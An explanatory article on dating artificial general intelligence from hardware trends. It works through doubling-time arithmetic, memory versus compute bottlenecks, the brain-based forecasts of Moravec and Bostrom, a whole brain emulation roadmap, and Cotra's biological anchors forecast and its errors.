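# Dating artificial general intelligence from compute and memory trends, and what a stall in memory growth would change

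## How a doubling trend becomes a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at human level. One long-standing way to forecast its arrival is to estimate how much computing hardware it would need, measure how quickly hardware is improving, and calculate the year in which there will be enough. This method appeals to forecasters partly because they can measure the rate of improvement from published chip specifications and reported sales. But nobody has measured how much hardware AGI requires, and forecasters have based their estimates on sources as different as the human brain and the training of recent language models.

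Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. They use the term "compute-centric models" for forecasts that project from processing power, hardware investment and training compute. They think compute trends have real predictive value because those trends follow from hardware economics. They also warn that the target depends on how AGI is defined. In a survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A hardware forecast has the same problem, since a more demanding definition of AGI may well require more hardware.

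### Compute and memory

"Compute" means processing power and the hardware that supplies it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is how many it performs each second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick for others, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits.

A chip also needs memory to hold the numbers it works on. Memory capacity is how many bytes the memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between the memory and the arithmetic units. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertical stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, mounted beside the processor with very wide data paths. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis describe HBM as a balance between SRAM, which is extremely fast but stores little in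 a given area, and standard DRAM, which is dense and cheap but has limited bandwidth. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware.

How much compute and memory a model needs depends on whether someone is training it or running it. In training, a developer passes a large amount of data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. Forecasters count the total FLOP this takes, and a faster machine performs the same total in less time. GPT-3's training run took two weeks; Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus supercomputer could complete it in under two hours. Training also takes more memory than running the same model, because the machine must store intermediate results and a record of how each parameter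 is changing.

Running a language model puts a different strain on the hardware, because the model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for every token the chip must read the parameters it uses from memory again. At two bytes each, the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 gigabytes, as the teaching page *Ch 4 — Memory* works out, which is more than one H100 can hold. At one byte each they fill 70 gigabytes and just fit. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so reading all the parameters takes about 21 milliseconds, and a single user can get at most 48 tokens a second. The same chip could do the arithmetic for one token, roughly 140 billion operations, in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Its arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time, which the newsletter author damnang2 considers the most basic constraint in designing chips to run models. Operators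 avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so that one reading yields a token for each of them. But doubling a chip's FLOP/s without increasing its bandwidth would give a single user almost no extra speed.

### The formula

Suppose that the hardware available today is H and that it doubles every T years. After one doubling time there is 2H, after two there is 4H, and after t years there is H × 2^(t/T). AGI requires R. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the wait, and therefore the date:

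**date = today + T × log2(R ÷ H)**

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between H and R, which must be in the same units, either bytes or FLOP/s. A forecaster who has a training requirement in total FLOP must first divide it by the number of seconds a developer would let the run last, and allow for chips running below their peak speed.

Say that today's best machine is too small by a factor of 1,000. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the gap is about ten doublings wide. At one doubling every two years, the pace that early forecasters assumed, closing it takes about 20 years. At one every nine months it takes about seven and a half. The nine-month pace is a measured one: *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of more than 500 machines, reports it for the performance of the leading AI systems. (Analysts often quote yearly growth instead. To convert,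 divide 1 by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor; growth of 2.5 times a year is a doubling every 0.76 years, or nine months.)

The forecast date is less sensitive to the requirement R than to the doubling time T. The wait grows with the logarithm of R, so a tenfold error in R shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, which is 6.6 years at the two-year pace and 2.5 years at the nine-month pace. The wait is directly proportional to T. In the example above, someone who assumes a doubling time of two years when the true figure is nine months will be off by more than 12 years, even if R is exactly right. A forecast can therefore be useful even when R is uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred, provided hardware is growing fast. But if R is uncertain by a factor of a billion, that is 30 doublings, or more than 22 years even at nine months each.

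This assumes that T and R stay constant for the whole wait, although better algorithms would lower R. It also assumes that hardware is the only thing missing.

### Memory as a second requirement

The same formula gives a separate date for memory, using memory's own shortfall and doubling time. If AGI strictly needs both enough compute and enough memory, the later of the two dates is the estimate for AGI, because a machine with enough compute but too little memory cannot run the system.

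Memory can reach its required level later than compute even when its shortfall is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that, in chip data for 2010 to 2023, computational performance doubled about every 2.3 years and memory capacity about every four. At those rates, a thousandfold shortfall in compute takes 23 years to close and a hundredfold shortfall in memory takes about 27, so a forecast from compute alone would be four years early. If the memory shortfall were a factor of 16, it would close in four doublings, or 16 years, and compute would set the date. Bandwidth can be added as a further requirement in the same way.

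Compute and memory can also change separately within a single generation of chips. Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, by Epoch AI's figures, but the same arithmetic speed. The later-date rule is the right place to start, but it is a first approximation because engineers can sometimes substitute one resource for the other.

### What Moore's law covers

The two-year doubling time comes from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore was describing only how many transistors manufacturers could economically put on a chip, though the term is often used more broadly. The "law" is an observed trend that manufacturers worked hard to sustain.

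Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed. For some decades speed rose too, because of a separate effect called Dennard scaling. Smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chipmakers could run them faster without overheating the chip. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive, who combined the growth in transistor counts with the gains in transistor speed to predict how fast performance would double. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept rising.

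Moore's law tracks the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's price, although cost was part of Moore's original framing. He counted components at the level of complexity that minimized the cost of each one. A chip's price also depends on the seller's margin and the rising cost of factories. Adding transistors to a processor also does not increase the capacity of the memory stack beside it.

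According to Epoch AI, AI chips have improved through denser transistors, better architectures and lower-precision arithmetic. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and the full drop from 32 to 4 raises throughput about eightfold. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further, so a forecast that extends the past trend in FLOP/s relies partly on a gain that chipmakers cannot repeat.

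### Four quantities that double at different rates

A hardware doubling time depends on what is measured. The narrowest measure is performance per chip, which Epoch AI estimates has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, doubling roughly every 18 months. That is faster than the 2.3-year doubling time in the older chip data, and lower-precision arithmetic contributed to the faster growth.

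Performance per dollar grows more slowly, because new chips cost more. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years. A separate Epoch AI calculation gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3, but covers only 2023 to 2025. It weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so the result reflects purchasing habits as well as engineering. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. Because the three-year window includes just one such switch, the 1.7-year estimate is an unreliable basis for projections over decades.

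The largest single system has grown much faster, at about 2.5 times a year since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes this growth equally to the number of chips in the leading systems and the speed of each chip, which both rose by a factor of 1.6 a year. The computing capacity of the largest data center has grown faster still. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s that September to 760,000 in May 2026. That estimate rests on ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data to reflect likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The largest data center also may not be the largest training cluster, since its owner may divide it among several jobs.

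The world's total stock of AI chips sold had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running. The stock tripled that year, a doubling time of under eight months. The amount added each quarter has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of quarterly sales gave a doubling time of seven months because its data went back to 2022 and included the 2023 surge. The stock's growth rate tends to move toward that of the additions. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as much as 2025 did, the stock will reach about 53 million H100 equivalents, 2.7 times its 2025 level.

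For the same thousandfold shortfall, the waits differ by a factor of four:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Wait for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| Performance per dollar, across chip generations | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Performance per dollar, weighted by spending | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Largest AI supercomputer | 9 months | 7.5 years |
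| Largest data center | 7 months | 6 years |
| World stock (2025 only) | 7.6 months | 6 years |

The row to use depends on the question. Whether some company could train a given model depends on the largest system. Whether a human-level machine would be affordable depends on performance per dollar, and forecasters who used the brain as their yardstick often framed the question this way. The world's stock helps determine how many copies could run at once. The resulting date is meaningful only if the requirement and the doubling time refer to the same quantity.

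Capacity can also be measured in ways other than FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6 figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips.

Growth in the fast rows comes largely from companies buying more chips. In the nine-month example, the number of chips grows 1.6 times a year for seven and a half years, which compounds to a factor of 34. Leading systems already contain more than 100,000 chips, so the forecast date assumes a single system with well over three million. Individual developers have been growing faster than the world as a whole, which cannot go on indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, if Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's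 total triples, they hold about 80% within five years. After that they can grow little faster than total supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level that Epoch AI expects to approach $1 trillion in 2026.

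## Matching the human brain, projections from 1970 to 2008

The first forecasters to date human-level AI from hardware trends based their requirement on the human brain, the only system known to think at that level. They estimated how much calculation and storage a brain amounts to, used that estimate as R, and derived the date from the falling price of computers. They expected human-level AI to need better software as well as hardware, but argued that slow machines had been holding AI back and that software would improve once researchers had faster ones. Human-level AI would then become practical, they argued, when a computer equal to the brain cost little enough to be worth building.

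### Good and Kurzweil

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, began guessing in the 1950s when an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive. He meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, which is a higher bar than AGI. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Good's 1959 guess that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 Good named 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

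The 1994 date comes from *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), in which Good based his predictions on the history of computers and programs. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had yet to arrive. Counting generations is a looser guide than a measured doubling time, but Good had also compared machines with brains directly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once.

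These early arguments also involved memory. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said the IBM 704, a vacuum-tube computer, might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human through conversation, by 2029. In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil describes Moore's law as a doubling of both speed and memory every 18 months for the same money, and on that description a forecaster needs only one trend line for both.

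### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked the method out in more detail in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). His evidence that the pace of AI progress depends on hardware came from robotics. A robot vision program could track a white line at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), follow complex gray patches at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, so from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to most AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec rated as barely the power of an insect's brain. After 1990 the available power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years machines began to read text and recognize speech.

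Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, held the opposite view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy writing that existing computers were already sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

To work out how much faster machines had to become, Moravec looked for a piece of the nervous system whose function engineers had already reproduced. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output travels down about a million nerve fibers, each of which carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes:

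**1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS**

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS for the retina by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain.

That answer depends heavily on the factor of 100,000, which comes from scaling by volume. Moravec's own counts are 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neurons would give a factor of only 1,000 and a requirement of 1 million MIPS. He had scaled by neuron count in the mid-1980s and got 10 million MIPS, presumably from different counts. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. An earlier estimate, written up in 1974 and based on switching operations, was about 1 million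 MIPS. His requirement thus rose a hundredfold in about 25 years. At the 12-month doubling time he saw in the late 1990s, that increase would delay the date by less than seven years.

The estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, as vision programs imitate the retina. Nobody had written such programs for most of the brain, so the estimate depends on the retina being typical.

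Moravec found some support for his estimate in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the comparison was not an independent test of his estimate.

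For memory, Moravec counted synapses, the connections between neurons, because the best evidence suggested that they store most of the brain's memory. He estimated that one byte could represent the distinguishable states of a synapse. The brain's 100 trillion synapses would then hold 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Moravec thought the match between 100 million megabytes and his figure of 100 million MIPS supported both estimates.

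### One megabyte per MIPS

Moravec did not treat memory as a separate hurdle, because he believed that computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each calculation they could perform in a second, or one megabyte per MIPS in his units. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand of each. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million of each, and a supercomputer of 1990 had a billion.

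He attributed this to what customers want. Dividing a machine's memory by its speed gives roughly the time it takes to run once through everything it holds, which is one second at one megabyte per MIPS. A machine with much less memory seems fast but can run only small programs, while one with much more can run large programs but keeps its user waiting. The original Apple Macintosh of 1984 ran at half a MIPS with an eighth of a megabyte, and people considered it very fast. The same processor ran larger programs at a tolerable speed with half a megabyte, verged on slow with one megabyte, and was intolerably slow with four. Buyers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory.

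By this explanation, the constant ratio of MIPS to megabytes reflects the market for general-purpose computers, where a person waits for the result. Moravec gave as exceptions audio and video processors, which had many MIPS for each megabyte, and automatic data libraries, which had many megabytes for each MIPS. The ratio later stopped holding for AI hardware too, as arithmetic speed grew faster than memory.

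If the brain needs one byte of memory per instruction per second, and computers supply memory in the same ratio, a forecaster can use one date for both memory and speed, because they have the same shortfall and the same doubling time. The figure for the brain depends on a guess of one byte per synapse. At ten bytes per synapse, the brain would need ten bytes per instruction per second, and memory would reach the required level later than speed.

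### Why the 2020s

Moravec's date depends on hardware prices. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, within a factor of 100 of his requirement, and he expected their successors to exceed that requirement within a decade. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

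Moravec's figures are enough to reconstruct his calculation. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, and matching the human brain required 100 million times as much, or 26.6 doublings. He reported that the doubling time fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months by the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, $1,000 would buy enough computing power in 2017 if it doubled every 12 months, in 2030 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2043 if it doubled every two years. His forecast of cheap enough machines in the 2020s falls between the first two dates.

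### Bostrom on speed and memory

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as the lower end of a range. He calculated the upper end from the number of signals in the brain, which has about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, at perhaps 5 bits per signal, which gives a total on the order of 10^17 operations a second. Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together and so duplicate one another's processing.

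He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. With doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between about 2015 and 2024. Those doubling times actually give dates up to two years earlier than his at the upper end. His dates are for when the world's best machines would have the hardware for human-equivalent AI, and he allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines that powerful. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years.

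Bostrom then considered memory and concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. Like Moravec, he estimated that computers had historically had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. If a synapse carries 100 signals a second, simulating it takes at least 100 operations a second. A synapse probably stores less than 100 bytes, and Bostrom considered one byte a more reasonable figure. At one byte per synapse, a computer fast enough to simulate the brain would have about 100 times the memory it needed.

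Bostrom saw one way that memory could be harder to provide than speed. If programmers could use Moravec's shortcut and simulate whole groups of neurons, the speed requirement would fall a thousandfold and might end up about ten times lower than the memory requirement. But he thought anyone who could cut the speed requirement by a factor of 1,000 could probably cut the memory requirement by a factor of ten. He concluded that memory was almost certainly not much harder to provide than speed, and left it out of his forecast. The argument is sound as long as computers supply well over one byte per 100 operations a second. If they supply less, the same reasoning implies that memory is the harder requirement to meet.

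Bostrom's lower date for speed was close. In an October 2005 postscript, he wrote that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. He also noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. In 2008 he added an estimate that the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50%.

### The 2008 roadmap

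*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) replaced the constant ratio between memory and processing with a separate trend for each. Its subject, whole brain emulation, is narrower than AGI. It means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Building such a model would not require a theory of intelligence, but running it might require a lot of hardware, depending on how much biological detail matters.

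From price data, they estimated that memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years, doubling about every 1.4 years. They used two trends for processing per dollar: tenfold growth every 3.7 years (doubling about every 1.1 years), based on supercomputer prices, and tenfold growth every 6.4 years (doubling about every 1.9 years), based on commodity computer prices. They then estimated the requirement at successive levels of detail and found the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it.

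Their memory estimates for one human brain are below. A compartment is a small segment of a neuron that the model treats as a unit.

| Level of detail | What the computer stores | Terabytes | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Brain region connectivity | 10^7 connections, 3 bytes each | 0.00003 | by 2008 |
| 3. Analog network of neuron populations | 10^13 connections, 5 bytes each | 50 | by 2008 |
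| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections, 8 bytes each | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, 10 one-byte variables each | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6. Metabolome (small molecules in each compartment) | 10^18 values, 1 byte each | 10^6 | 2029 |
| 7. Proteome (proteins as well) | 10^19 values, 1 byte each | 10^7 | 2034 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 values, 1 byte each | 10^8 | 2038 |
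| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^21 values, 1 byte each | 10^9 | 2043 |
| 10. Behavior of single molecules | 10^25 molecules, 31 bytes each | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2069 |

For processing, they multiplied the number of elements by the operations that each one needs per time step and by the number of steps in a second:

| Level | Elements × operations × steps a second | FLOP/s | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, commodity trend |
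|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | 10^19 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | 10^20 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | 10^21 × 10^3 × 10^6 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

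Sandberg and Bostrom gave no processing estimate for level 2, and no processing or memory estimate for the coarsest level (computational modules) or the finest (quantum states). The level 4 processing figure appears to contain an error, because its factors multiply to 10^19. Correcting it would move the supercomputer date from 2019 to about 2023. A billion-dollar project could reach each memory requirement 14.4 years earlier, and each processing requirement 11.1 or 19.1 years earlier, depending on the trend.

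At level 6, the metabolome, memory is affordable in 2029, but processing is not until 2044 on the faster trend or 2087 on the slower one. The earliest date for the emulation is therefore 2044. At least one later article on AI forecasting mistakenly gave the memory date, 2029, for this level, which is 15 years too early.

At every level from 5 upward, enough processing becomes available later than enough memory because a detailed simulation performs many operations on each stored number. This is true even though processing improves faster than memory on the supercomputer trend. At level 6, the simulation recalculates every value 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations each time, so each byte needs 10 million operations a second, compared with one in Moravec's estimate.

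Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that full human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models (level 5) are detailed enough. That holds on the supercomputer trend, but on the commodity trend, emulation by 2049 requires a billion-dollar budget.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later turned the roadmap into a probability distribution over arrival dates. He ran 100,000 scenarios that varied the level of detail, budget, hardware growth, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. Among scenarios where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half fell between 2053 and 2080. He left out memory because he judged that storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing was.

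### Moravec's figures and a current AI rack

Moravec's targets were 10^14 instructions a second, 100 terabytes and a price of $1,000. A natural comparison is Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI processors linked closely enough to work as one. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and has about 20 terabytes of HBM. The price below covers only the processors, at $34,000 each, which is what Nvidia's flagship chip cost in 2022, so a rack probably costs more.

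| | Moravec's target | One H100 | GB300 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 100 | 0.08 | about 20 |
| Price | $1,000 | $34,000 | $2.4 million or more |
| Bytes per operation a second | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 |

The rack is about 1,800 times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain and has a fifth of the memory. An instruction on a 1990s computer is not equivalent to a 16-bit FLOP, and AI chips rarely run at their peak speed, but neither difference is nearly large enough to account for a factor of 1,800. The memory result is less certain. The rack has under 40 terabytes even if we count the ordinary memory attached to its general-purpose processors. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite theoretical work that supports about one bit per synapse instead of one byte. The brain's memory would then be 12.5 terabytes, which fits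 in a single rack.

Moravec's price forecast was close for speed but far off for memory. At the H100's 2022 price, $1,000 buys about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 30% of his target. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, $1,000 will buy the full target in about 2026 or 2027, within the decade he named. The same $1,000 buys only 2.4 gigabytes of the H100's memory, about 1/40,000 of his target. A home computer with ordinary DRAM would provide more memory for the money but would still fall far short.

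Present hardware also reverses Bostrom's argument that speed, rather than memory, is the bottleneck. His argument required machines to have more than one byte of memory for every 100 operations per second, and the rack has one byte for every 9,000. The rack already exceeds his upper estimate of the brain's speed, 10^17 operations per second, but storing his 5 × 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take 500 terabytes, the memory of 25 racks.

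Memory is even more of a constraint for the roadmap's level 4 spiking network. Six racks would supply its listed 10^18 FLOP/s (56 racks if the figure should be 10^19), but holding its 8,000 terabytes would take 400. At level 5, compute is the main constraint again. 500 racks could store the model, but running it in real time would take more than 55,000.

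## Current forecasts based on training compute

Forecasters who date AGI from hardware now mostly ask when a company will be able to train a sufficiently capable model, rather than when $1,000 will buy the processing power of a brain. They measure the compute required in total training FLOP. A company can train a stronger model by spending more, by getting more FLOP per dollar, or by finding algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Multiplying the growth factors for spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency gives the growth in what forecasters call effective compute.

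The formula for the date stays the same, with effective compute as the growing quantity. But on current estimates the doubling time is under four months instead of two years.

### How much of the growth comes from hardware

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates the three rates from past trends. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in AI hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten.

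The early forecasters' two-year doubling is equivalent to growth of 1.41 times a year. With that figure in place of 1.5, effective compute still grows 10.6 times a year, and hardware supplies about a seventh of the doublings:

| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of doublings (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar, doubling every two years | 1.41 | 0.50 | 15% |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5 | 1.32 | 39% |
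| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.58 | 47% |
| Effective compute | 10.6 | 3.41 | |

Closing a thousandfold gap would take 20 years with improvements in compute per dollar alone and 2.9 years with all three factors. If compute per dollar, the trend that early forecasters relied on, stopped improving while the other two factors kept their pace, closing the gap would take 3.4 years, about six months longer.

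That is true only for short waits, because spending cannot grow 2.5 times a year for long. AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and ten years at that rate would multiply it by about 9,500, to many times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues calculate that tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion in a decade, but they also consider what happens if investment stops growing. The computing cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall by at least three quarters each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. With flat spending, hardware improving at the two-year pace would supply about a quarter of the remaining growth, and the thousandfold gap would take 4.8 years to close.

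Algorithmic efficiency contributes the most and is the hardest of the three factors to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of three to six each year.

### Recent growth in compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

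The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed during that period, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. The computing power of shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

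Epoch AI's 2.5 is growth in computing capacity, so it already includes improvements in hardware. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use 2.5 for growth in spending, which they then multiply by hardware improvements. Replacing both of their factors with Epoch AI's figure gives effective compute growth of 2.5 × 3, or 7.5 times a year instead of 11.25.

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, because even the largest run uses a small part of the world's chips. The biggest data center in May 2026 had the computing power of 760,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a 100-day run there would perform about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the figure for Grok 4's training. A larger run would need a bigger site, more time or several sites working together. Epoch AI's list of planned sites shows Meta's Hyperion reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. If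 builders keep to that schedule, the computing power of the largest data center will double about every eight months, slightly slower than the seven-month pace since August 2024.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which applied the older brain comparisons to training compute. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed to *train* such a system, whereas Moravec and Bostrom had estimated the computation needed to run one.

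The starting point was GPT-3, which had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra estimated the training compute required as a probability distribution, weighting several biological comparisons. Her central comparison was a model that computes about as much as a human brain. The tasks it had to learn could last from seconds to years, and longer tasks need more training compute because the model must do more work before getting feedback on whether it succeeded. Her most demanding comparison was with all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history.

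These comparisons differ enormously, but the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the highest and lowest largely cancel out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of the forecast's record. Keeping only the brain comparison, with tasks of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates.

Cotra then used trends in the price of compute, willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress to project how much compute would be available for training. Her median date was in the early 2050s, but in 2022 she moved it to 2040. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, she attributed the change largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events in the world.

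### What Cotra got wrong

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research, and his median was 2043. Two years later John Crox compared both forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Astral Codex Ten gives the resulting growth rates, from which the first figure below follows by division:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
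|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for training | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The forecasts of physical compute were fairly good, including those of the enormous growth in spending. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the error came from the forecasts of algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. They found that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers cannot directly optimize the compute needed to train something nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. Later research found that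 measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, and Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left. Even at the study's rate, effective compute would have grown only about 4.7 times a year.

The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 21.6 years, in 2042, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 11.7 years, in late 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow down. When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

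Alexander's conclusion that the method was sound and one bad input made its answer wrong is too generous, at least for now. Nobody has tested the compute requirement, because AGI has not arrived, and the date of 2030 agrees only with what many forecasters currently believe. The data since 2020 confirm only that compute could be projected fairly well and that algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed.

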